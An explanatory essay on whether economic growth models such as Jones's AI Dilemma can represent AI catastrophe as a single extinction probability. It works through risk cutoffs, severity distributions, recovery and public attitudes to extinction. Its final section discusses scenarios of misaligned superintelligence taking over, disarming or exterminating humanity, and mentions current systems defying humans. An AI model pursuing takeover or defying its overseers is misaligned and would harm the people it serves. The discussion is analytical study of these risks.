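# Can AI catastrophe be modelled as extinction or nothing?

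## The extinction term in growth models and the claim behind it

Growth models are equations that describe how output and living standards change over time. Economists use them to study how much richer artificial intelligence (AI) could make people, and some have added the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. They usually do this in the simplest way, by assuming a stated probability that everyone dies and that otherwise nobody does. That part of a model is its *binary extinction term*.

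The extinction term reflects a worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system had goals that conflicted with human ones, people might be unable to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, holds a version of this worry that fits the binary term almost exactly. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Other people see most of the danger in outcomes that leave many or most people alive, such as a pandemic designed with AI's help or a slow loss of human influence over government and the economy. In their view, a model in which extinction is the only possible catastrophe leaves out most of what can go wrong.

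The clearest example of the extinction term comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for very fast growth. In his view, AI is most likely to be dangerous if it is powerful enough to transform living standards. Notes on a lecture he gave that year, from the Princeton webinar series Markus Academy (2023), contrast AI with nuclear technology, which poses a similar threat without a comparable benefit.

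### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner who makes only one choice on everyone's behalf, the number of years T to run an advanced AI.

- Consumption per person, which is what the average person spends on goods and services, grows at a rate g. After T years it has gone from c₀ to c = c₀·e^(gT).
- Each year carries a probability δ that the AI kills everyone, so humanity comes through with probability e^(−δT).

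To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever. He sets the utility of being dead (utility is the economist's measure of how well off a person is) to zero. With N people and a planner who discounts the future at rate ρ a year, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀·e^(gT)).

The factor e^(−δT) is the binary extinction term. It multiplies the value of everyone's entire future by the probability that humanity survives. The outcome in which the AI kills everyone adds nothing to the sum because no one is left to benefit.

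Now suppose the planner considers one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c) per person. The benefit is growth of g in consumption, worth g·c·u′(c) per person, where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of spending. N and ρ appear on both sides and cancel, so population size and patience make no difference in this version. Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) gives the rule. The planner runs the AI until

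v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, based on a standard estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth around $10 million. That is roughly $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, against consumption of about $40,000 a year. The right-hand side, g/δ, is the AI's ratio of benefit to danger, which equals 10 with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. So the planner keeps using the AI as people get richer and v(c) rises from 6, and stops when it reaches 10.

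How soon that happens depends on *risk aversion*, written γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones uses the form that economists call constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

In the logarithmic case each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, without limit. With γ above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility cannot exceed the constant ū. Jones picks ū in each case so that v equals 6 today. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's utility is then 6, and the ceiling is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise a person's utility by only one sixth if γ = 2 and one twelfth if γ = 3, while death would remove all six units.

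With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the rule in Jones's paper gives these answers:

| Risk aversion γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption, which is about the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. The planner with γ = 2 stops after four and a half years.

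Doubling the yearly risk to 2% lowers the ratio g/δ to 5. Life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up", which should make a reader especially wary of the 33%, since raising one of them by a percentage point reduces that figure to zero.

Two refinements follow from the dependence of v(c) on income. Poorer people have a lower v(c), so under the same rule they should accept more risk than rich people. The result also depends on the planner's alternative to AI. The simple model has no growth without AI, which makes deploying it look more attractive. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a commentary on Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the AI period. In the calibration most affected by this change, the best running time falls from 37 years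 to 15, and in another the planner no longer deploys the AI at all.

### One gamble and its cutoff

Jones's richer model replaces the question "how long?" with "yes or no?". The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does. If the planner adopts it, then with probability δ every human dies immediately. (This δ is a one-off probability, where the earlier one was yearly.) If humanity survives, consumption grows faster from then on, and people may also live longer. Writing U for the discounted sum of everyone's utility over time, adoption makes sense when

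U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI),

and so the *risk cutoff*, the highest one-off probability of catastrophe at which the planner still adopts, is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

A worked example shows why the cutoff is low. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. He discounts the future at 1% a year, net of births. With γ = 2, his formula gives a future without AI worth 325 units of utility per person alive today, and a future with AI and 10% growth worth 341.7. Growth five times as fast raises the value of the future by only about 5%, because most of that value comes from being alive with an income people will have anyway. A 4.9% chance of extinction is therefore enough to cancel the gain.

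The cutoffs from Jones's calibration follow. "Infinite consumption" means a *singularity*, an extreme case in which runaway growth immediately makes consumption unlimited.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
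| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption barely changes the cutoff when γ is 2 or more, because utility is close to its ceiling either way. When γ is 1 or less, the cutoff under a singularity is 100%, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones calls this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both concern whether people are alive and neither loses value as people get richer. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer can reasonably trade one cause of death for another. To check that the result does not depend on population growth, he uses a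 simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year, live a fixed span and enjoy constant utility. Doubling that span justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With a much lower discount rate, γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction is now a larger loss. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. The 91% comes from an enormous number of extra life-years in the far future, and it probably reflects how such sums behave when the discount rate is nearly zero more than it reflects anything about AI.

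These figures come from the working paper. The published version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights*, has an essentially identical abstract, and Jones's later accounts mostly agree with the figures. In a 2024 interview with Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he gives the same one-in-three gamble, the same immediate stop if the risk doubles, and a rise in the cutoff from 4% to 25% or more if mortality halves. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. One figure differs in his lecture slides, Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where the cutoff falls to "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. That is right for γ = 3, but for γ = 2 the working paper's formula gives 4.9%, as in the worked case above, so the slide most likely combines the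 two cases by mistake.

The growth assumption deserves more doubt than the arithmetic. Jones chose 10% as a generous assumption about AI. Since then, he and Chris Tonetti have simulated automation in an economy where the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. Growth eventually explodes in those simulations, "but slowly", according to Jones's slides of February 2026. With 4% growth instead of 10%, the same formula at γ = 2 gives a lower cutoff of 2.5%.

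Jones keeps the binary term in his later work on safety spending. The planner can spend an amount x to reduce a one-off probability of catastrophe, δ(x), and everything after the catastrophe is again worth zero. His rough argument for spending does not depend on growth. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when he estimates the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He thinks about $100 billion of American spending on AI safety is easy to justify.

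### What the single term leaves out

The $100,000 calculation would come out the same if AI were certain to kill 1% of the population and spare everyone else, as Jones acknowledges at the end of his paper. His planner treats "10% of the population dies" and "a 10% chance that everyone dies" as equivalent because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that the second is worse, since it also ends everything that would have come afterwards, and Jones notes that their view could lead to more conservative cutoffs. So on his assumptions the binary term can also represent many disasters short of extinction, as long as what counts is the expected loss, meaning probability multiplied by severity.

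The extinction term cannot represent an outcome where people survive in a much worse position. Everyone in the 2023 model is either dead or benefiting from AI-driven growth, so no one survives poorer than people today or loses their say over how the world goes. Jones now describes more limited harms as well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and argues that damage to a single link can be very costly when the economy depends on all of them. The 2023 model cannot represent an attack on the banks, which would hurt a great many people but leave nearly all of them alive.

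Placing such outcomes requires a scale. *Severity* is how bad an outcome is, from 0 for no loss to 1 for an outcome as bad as extinction. Jones's planner knows only the two ends. In between, the number depends on what the scale measures, and three quantities are in common use:

- **Deaths.** A plague that killed one person in ten would have a severity of 0.1.
- **Living standards.** This counts what survivors lose in income, health and comfort. A collapse that threw the world back to the incomes of 1870 could score high here even if it killed few people.
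- **Human control of the future.** This concerns whether people still decide what happens to them and their descendants. If AI systems ran everything and kept humanity in comfort, deaths and living standards might both register almost no loss, while this measure came close to 1.

Extinction scores 1 on every scale of damage, so part of the binary term's appeal is that nobody has to choose a scale. Any other outcome requires that choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) as a "family of endpoints" that includes irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. It puts recoverable disasters in a separate branch. On this account, mortality alone cannot measure how bad an outcome is. A few thousand survivors with no prospect of rebuilding are not extinct, but a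 death count would score their situation above 0.99 for reasons that have little to do with what makes it terrible. The paper also rejects a single linear scale of damage. That objection has force, because a number between 0 and 1 is meaningful only once someone has decided how many deaths the loss of self-government is equivalent to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, shows how awkward that decision is in practice. The experts rated 24 risks on a graded scale. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democratic norms. The paper acknowledges that these anchors may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100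 million deaths than to one million. The catastrophic band is also very wide, running from a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000 (a severity of roughly 0.0001), to the death of everyone. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but those probabilities cannot go into Jones's formula as δ, since almost nobody would read them as probabilities of extinction.

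### The claim under test

A *severity distribution* assigns a probability to every level of severity, whereas δ is the probability of the highest level only. In Jones's model, the distribution has probability 1 − δ at severity zero and δ at severity one, with nothing in between. A distribution is *bimodal* when it has two separate peaks with little probability between them. Jones's distribution is the extreme case, and a forecast with a few percent of its probability between the peaks could still be bimodal.

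A single number hides this difference. Two forecasters might each think there is a 20% chance that AI leads to catastrophe. One puts the whole 20% on extinction, while the other spreads it evenly over disasters that kill anywhere from one person in a hundred to everyone. Asked for their p(doom), the usual shorthand for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, both may well say 20%.

Published estimates have this ambiguity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the risk at 10–20%, and Elon Musk puts it at around 20%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%, but for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not mean that everyone dies. Hinton adds that anyone who gives such numbers is guessing, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks such an outcome is less likely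 than a nuclear holocaust.

These guesses of 10–20% can be compared directly with Jones's cutoffs only if the forecaster means extinction. They are well above the 4.9% risk that a planner with γ = 2 would tolerate for fast growth alone, but below the 29% the same planner would tolerate if AI also halved mortality. If half of the 10–20% is for outcomes that most people survive, the figure to compare with the cutoffs is lower, and how much lower depends on how bad those outcomes are.

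All of these forecasts put their largest share of probability on "no catastrophe", except those from people who think disaster nearly certain. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would probably end in extinction. If they are right, there is hardly a second peak. The other forecasters agree on the peak at zero, so that peak alone cannot support the binary term. They disagree about the remaining 10% or 20%. The single extinction term rests on the claim that nearly all of this remainder sits in one peak at the far end, because AI that goes badly wrong would kill everyone or almost everyone. The rival view is that the remainder spreads over a wide range of severities, including many outcomes where most people live but lose something else.

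## When the shape of the outcomes changes the answer

Jones's adoption model can still use a single number to represent a forecast that spreads its risk over many severities. Choosing that number is difficult, and the chance of extinction is usually the wrong choice.

### One number for any shape

Let U_ai be total welfare if AI succeeds and U₀ total welfare without AI. Suppose there are several bad outcomes, and call any one of them j. It has probability π_j, and it destroys a share ℓ_j of the welfare that successful AI would have brought, so that (1 − ℓ_j)·U_ai is left. Success has whatever probability remains. Expected welfare after adoption is then

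(1 − Σπ_j)·U_ai + Σπ_j(1 − ℓ_j)·U_ai = (1 − Σπ_jℓ_j)·U_ai.

The planner adopts if this is more than U₀, which rearranges to

Σπ_jℓ_j < 1 − U₀/U_ai = δ*.

The left side is the expected loss. The right side is the same cutoff that Jones derives, and his rule is the special case of one bad outcome with ℓ = 1. So a model with only an extinction term gives the right decision for any severity distribution, provided δ is set to the expected loss.

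Suppose there is a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys 40% of welfare. The expected loss is 2% + 4% = 6%, which is above the 4.9% cutoff for fast growth with γ = 2, so the planner should refuse. A planner who entered only the 2% chance of extinction would adopt. Entering the 12% chance of any catastrophe would lead the planner to refuse, but the planner would also wrongly refuse if the cutoff were 8%.

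The same calculation gives different results for the two forecasters who both say 20%. If severity means the share of people who die, the expected loss is 20% for the forecaster who puts all the risk on extinction and about 10% for the one who spreads it evenly across severities. A planner with a cutoff of 15% should adopt on the spread-out forecast and refuse on the extinction forecast.

Severity ℓ is measured against a future in which AI succeeds, so an outcome can have a positive severity without harming anyone. If AI disappointed and growth stayed at 2%, the severity would be exactly δ*, because the planner would have missed the entire gain from adoption.

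As Jones notes, a certain 10% death toll counts the same as a 10% chance of extinction. This is because the factor e^(−δT) in his running-time model can be either the probability that all N people survive or the fraction of N who survive for certain, and welfare is the same either way. The equivalence holds only if the dead are never replaced, welfare is proportional to the number of people, and the survivors live as well as they would have without the disaster. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt.

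### Disasters that people recover from

Suppose a catastrophe kills half the population, and the gap between the actual population and what it would have been then closes at a rate k a year. After t years the shortfall is 0.5·e^(−kt). Let r be the effective discount rate, which in Jones's baseline is 2% (1% for impatience net of births, plus 1% mortality), and hold utility per person constant. The undamaged future is worth 1/r per person and the damage comes to 0.5/(r + k), so the lost share is

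ℓ = 0.5·r/(r + k).

If half the population dies and r and k are both 2%, only 25% of welfare is lost. The table shows the share lost at other rates.

| Speed of recovery | r = 2% | r = 0.5% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5% a year (gap halves in 139 years) | 40% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 2% a year (gap halves in 35 years) | 25% | 10% | 2.4% |

The loss from extinction is 100% in every column. To a planner with a very low discount rate, a 42% chance of losing half of humanity and recovering at 2% a year is about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. As r approaches zero, the loss from the recoverable disaster approaches zero as a share of the loss from extinction, so a patient planner could seemingly ignore everything except extinction.

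That conclusion is too quick, because the cutoff also falls with r. Jones has a formula for the case in which AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where v is the value of a year of life, 6 today, and g₀ is growth without AI, 2%. With γ = 2 the cutoff is 7.1% at r = 2% and only 0.7% at r = 0.1%. Dividing each cutoff by the severity of the recoverable disaster (25% and 2.4%) gives the highest probability of that disaster the planner would accept, and it is 29% both times. People without AI would have grown richer anyway and drawn closer to the ceiling on utility, so infinite consumption is only a head start, and it fades at 2% a year, just as the population gap does. The match is exact because the two rates are equal.

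A low discount rate makes recoverable disasters small compared with extinction, but not compared with the benefits of faster growth. For a forecaster who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and the recoverable loss of half the population a 20% chance, the expected loss at r = 0.1% is 0.58%. That is just under the cutoff, and more than four fifths of it comes from the recoverable disaster. Longer lives would change this, because that benefit does not fade. When Jones lowers the discount rate and lets AI halve mortality, the cutoff rises and a recoverable disaster hardly matters.

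All of this depends on k being above zero. If the survivors could not rebuild, the lost share would be 50% at any discount rate.

### Whether extinction costs more than the deaths

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known statement of the view opposed to that of Jones's planner. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation began a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the war that kills everyone destroys nearly all of human history.

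Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the future happiness that extinction prevents. The second group cares little for the sum of happiness but would mourn the sciences, the arts and the progress towards a just world that people had yet to achieve.

The model can represent the utilitarians' view with only a lower discount rate. At Jones's 2%, everything more than a century away makes up about 14% of the value of the future, and extending the future to a billion years adds nothing noticeable. If 99% of people die and the gap closes at 2% a year, the catastrophe is 49.5% as severe as extinction at a 2% discount rate and 4.7% as severe at 0.1%. Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%. The recovery formula gives that ratio at a discount rate of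 about 0.000002% a year.

People who value humanity's achievements for their own sake need an extra term. Suppose any future with people in it has an additional value V, whatever their number or income, and write a = V/U_ai. If π_x is the probability of extinction and L the expected loss as before, the planner adopts when

L + a·π_x < δ*.

With a = 0 this is the old rule. With a = 1 each percentage point of extinction risk counts double, and the cutoff for extinction alone falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%, the direction Jones expected. The planner now has to know the chance of extinction as well as the expected loss. When a is very large, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of extinction.

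Welfare could also rise less than proportionally with population. If it rose with the square root of the number of people, killing 10% of them would reduce welfare by 5%, killing half would reduce it by 29%, and killing 99% would reduce it by 90%. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), applies a version of this idea to a case where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The accepted risk is 30% in the original model and 8% when welfare rises much less than proportionally with population. The 8% is hard to interpret, because when the model started from today's population, the result hardly changed however fast the population grew after AI. This suggests that most of the fall probably comes from no longer counting extra people as a benefit, and little of it from a greater aversion to extinction.

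Some philosophers reject the special loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes the antinatalist position that choosing extinction over survival can be obligatory even if the additional people would have been happy and harmed nobody. For an antinatalist, *a* is zero or negative.

Most members of the public seem to side with Parfit's opponents, at least at first. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% and a catastrophe that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. In the two main samples, 78% to 92% of each group ranked the outcomes in the expected order. Those people then said which gap was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The table gives the percentage of them who chose the second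 gap, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | 1,251 British participants | 855 American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students the share rose from 37% for the plain question to 77% for the utopia. A small group of people devoted to reducing existential risk mostly gave Parfit's answer either way (86% and 95%). All the differences from the plain question in the table were statistically significant except for sterilisation in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future. In a blog post, Schubert (2019) calls lay views on the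 badness of extinction "relatively unstable", which seems right, since one added paragraph can double the share.

The experiments do not isolate any special loss from extinction beyond the loss of individual people. By headcount alone, killing 80% has a severity of 0.8 and killing the remaining 20% adds 0.2. But if the population recovers steadily, the severity of losing 80% is 0.8·r/(r + k), where r is the discount rate and k the recovery rate, and this falls below one half once k exceeds 0.6r. Someone who discounted at 2% a year and expected the population gap to close at more than 1.2% a year should therefore give Parfit's answer, that killing the last 20% is the greater loss, even without valuing humanity over and above its members. Participants read in the reminder that recovery was possible and in the utopia version that it happened, so both could have worked by changing their expectations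 rather than their values. In a separate American sample of 183, the average answer to whether an extra happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above neutral.

Jones's remark about what many people feel concerns a slightly different comparison, between a certain loss and a gamble. Economists call preferring the certain loss *catastrophe aversion*, which *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. The paper lists 19 results from earlier surveys, of which thirteen point to the opposite preference, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. One of the exceptions, the 1982 technical note *Equity and Public Risk*, found that a majority preferred one certain death among N people to giving each of the N an independent 1-in-N risk.

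Wording matters a great deal here too. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average. When the options listed deaths, 78% took the gamble. When they listed lives saved, 72% took the certain outcome. There are also sensible reasons to want deaths to come together. Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly on the same plane, since that leaves each person's risk unchanged and almost rules out bereavement. (The same argument, applied to the whole species, sounds much worse.)

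Most of these surveys asked about fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to extinction, which would also mean the loss of the future. They do make it doubtful that the public dislikes large gambles with lives in general. It is also unclear whether people multiply probability by severity at all. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value and told them to apply it, but their priorities did not change. In another of the studies, participants ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. These findings don't show that the planner's rule is wrong, but they do show that neither Jones's planner nor Parfit can be taken to represent the public's views.

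### Outcomes worse than death

If a catastrophe left survivors with lives worse than death, which have negative utility in Jones's model, total welfare would be below zero and ℓ would be above 1.

His own utility function allows outcomes worse than extinction. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average today. It reaches zero at one seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year. If survivors were stuck for ever at a tenth of the average, their utility would be −3 a year, which totals −150 at a 2% discount rate, compared with +341.7 for a successful AI future. The severity would be 1 + 150/341.7 = 1.44, so a 1% chance of this outcome would count as much as a 1.44% chance of extinction.

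I would not put much faith in the 1.44. At the living standards of the least developed countries, about one fiftieth of American ones, the function gives a utility of −43, which implies that ordinary life there is far worse than death.

The trouble starts well before utility turns negative. In a note to one of his graphs, Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life can hardly be worth less than a year's consumption, since anyone would give up their consumption to have it. With γ = 2, the function breaks that limit once consumption falls below two sevenths of today's average. The level at which utility reaches zero also depends on γ. It is a little over a quarter of today's consumption if γ = 3, and about one four-hundredth if utility is logarithmic. Economists fit these curves to choices people make near American incomes, so the curves are poor guides to destitution.

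Another problem is that utility with γ above 1 has an upper limit but no lower limit. If survivors have a thousandth of today's consumption, the severity at γ = 2 is about 146, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of that future counts as much as a 15% chance of extinction. Climate economists have met the same problem. As Rheinberger and Treich recount, Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle risks whose extreme outcomes are too likely for how bad they are, and much of the response concerned this family of utility functions. In ethics, Parfit thought that a similarly lopsided view, which capped the value of extra happy lives but not the badness of suffering, led to absurd conclusions.

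Modellers can set a floor by hand, but the floor then determines how bad the worst outcomes are. The stronger case for severities above 1 comes from futures in which people suffer or live in captivity with no way out, conditions that consumption does not measure. Such futures are also hard to represent with an extinction term. The rule Σπ_jℓ_j < δ* still works, but the expected loss can exceed 100%, and then it cannot be treated as a probability.

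### Two peaks on which scale?

A severity distribution therefore does not need two peaks for a single term to represent it fairly. A flat one will do if the planner maximises expected welfare and someone has worked out the severities. Two peaks are not enough either. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance that AI kills 99% of people. Counted in deaths, it is strongly bimodal, but entering it as a 10% chance of extinction can greatly overstate the expected loss. If the survivors rebuild at 2% a year and the discount rate r is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.47%, about twenty times smaller than the 10% loss from the extinction term. The size of that gap depends on the assumed recovery and the discount rate.

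If the 10% is a future of permanent misery with a severity of 1.44 instead of extinction, the forecast still has two peaks, but the extinction term understates the expected loss, which is 14.4%. The answer then depends on whether death is the worst thing that can happen to people. For anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake, the shape of the outcomes matters less than the probability of extinction, which the planner has to count separately.

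A two-peaked distribution of outcomes simplifies the calculation if nearly all the bad outcomes are about as bad as extinction in welfare, not just in deaths. The expected loss is then almost the same as the probability of catastrophe, so a forecaster's p(doom) can go straight into Jones's formula. Otherwise someone also has to estimate how bad the outcomes would be, and people who publish estimates of p(doom) rarely do.

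## The argument that a conflict with superintelligence kills almost nobody or everybody

The claim that AI disasters would mostly be about as bad as extinction is easiest to defend if severity is measured in deaths. In a 2026 note, John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, argued that superintelligence will probably kill either relatively few people or all of them. He was disagreeing with Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended) seized power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Levin's forecast below covers all outcomes, not only takeovers.

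| Share of people killed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Everyone, or all but a tiny remnant in "zoo-like" captivity | 29% |

If disasters in the middle row kill half of humanity on average, they add 4 percentage points to the expected loss in deaths, and the bottom row adds 29. An extinction term of 29% would therefore capture close to nine tenths of the total. The missing 4 points could still matter. Jones's cutoff for γ = 2, 10% growth and halved mortality also happens to be 29%, so a planner who entered only Levin's bottom row would be undecided, while one who entered 33% would refuse. (This treats the dead as never replaced.)

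### Why the middle might be nearly empty

In one common scenario, an AI with no particular wish to kill anyone expands its industry so fast that it ruins the environment, and billions die as a side effect. Levin thinks this is unlikely because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die without a fight, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly. It would also need a "Goldilocks-level" preference for keeping humans alive, strong enough to make it take power by a less efficient, nonlethal method but too weak to stop it from killing billions afterwards.

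Levin also expects defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals and drug factories greatly reduce deaths in a pandemic, and an army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy. But when hospitals overflow and factories shut, deaths can rise more than tenfold, and massacres can follow an army's defeat. Levin thinks that human defences, including electricity grids and supply chains, would either contain a hostile superintelligence early or collapse and leave nothing to prevent extermination. He worries most about threats that multiply, such as engineered viruses and robots that build more robots.

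Another argument concerns overkill. For thousands of years nobody could destroy a city centre in one blow, but within a few decades of Hiroshima people could do it tens of thousands of times over. Levin sees no reason why a rapidly improving superintelligence would stop at the power to kill billions when it could acquire the power to kill trillions. Systems that are weak enough or friendly enough would kill few people, many others would kill everyone, and only a small share of combinations of power and intent would kill about half. He compares this to airliner accidents, where most kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone, and few kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces that result.

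Finally, an AI might act irrationally. Arguments that it would spare people often assume that it would notice how little it would lose by doing so. Levin says that when current systems defy humans, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious character. He imagines a future system that kills everyone, even at great risk to itself, after a physics experiment upsets its whole picture of the world.

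### Would the survivors still be a threat?

The arguments about resistance and overkill are hard to combine. An AI has a reason to exterminate survivors only if they can still harm it, and one that could kill trillions would have little to fear from a few hundred million people with no army or power stations. The arguments fit together best for an AI that is strong enough to win a war but still threatened by the survivors. Such an AI may well exist for a while, but Levin needs extermination to be the usual result for much stronger AIs too.

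Human wars seldom end in either of the ways Levin describes. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, note that states at war with each other are far more likely than the sides in a civil war to negotiate an end to the fighting. One explanation is that battles reveal who is likely to win, so both sides can settle without fighting to the end. People facing a superior AI could surrender too. Levin can reply that a surrender is only worth accepting if the AI trusts people to stay disarmed or can make sure that they do. That reply is reasonable for a weak AI but much less convincing for a strong one, which could more easily keep people disarmed.

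The Goldilocks range may also be wider than its name suggests. Sparing people during a war could make the AI lose, whereas sparing the survivors afterwards might take very few of its resources. An AI with a weak preference for human survival could therefore kill billions of people and still spare everyone else.

Humans' treatment of other species shows what can happen without organised resistance. In a rough exercise in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. His estimates of the share of species that a newly dominant species drives extinct range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7% over fifty years. Human arrival wiped out many large animals, but far more species declined or lost land without disappearing. Combining this with other comparisons, such as past inventions and known extinction threats, he gets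 average starting estimates of 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070. For the share of human resources that AI would control, the averages are 16% to 26%.

Levin could rightly object that animals do not plan a counterattack, so the comparison is weak evidence about a war. But it shows that a much stronger party can do enormous damage to a weaker one without wiping it out, which is the outcome he considers improbable.

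### How far a collapse would go

A tenfold rise in deaths can still fall far short of extinction. Suppose a pandemic infects everyone and kills 0.5% of people when hospitals work. If hospitals collapse and the death rate rises tenfold, 5% of people die. That is about 400 million deaths, which puts it in the middle row of Levin's table. To reach the bottom row, the disease would have to infect and kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places. An engineered disease might do that, but then the disease itself would account for most of the deaths, and the collapse of hospitals would add fairly little.

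Deaths in wars do sometimes jump suddenly. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that they sometimes rise by a factor of 10 or even 100 from one year to the next, and fall by the same factors about as often. In Guatemala's civil war, for example, deaths rose from around 2,000 a year to 10,000 in the early 1980s and then fell back. The most common change was none, partly because the data for many wars divide a total evenly among the years.

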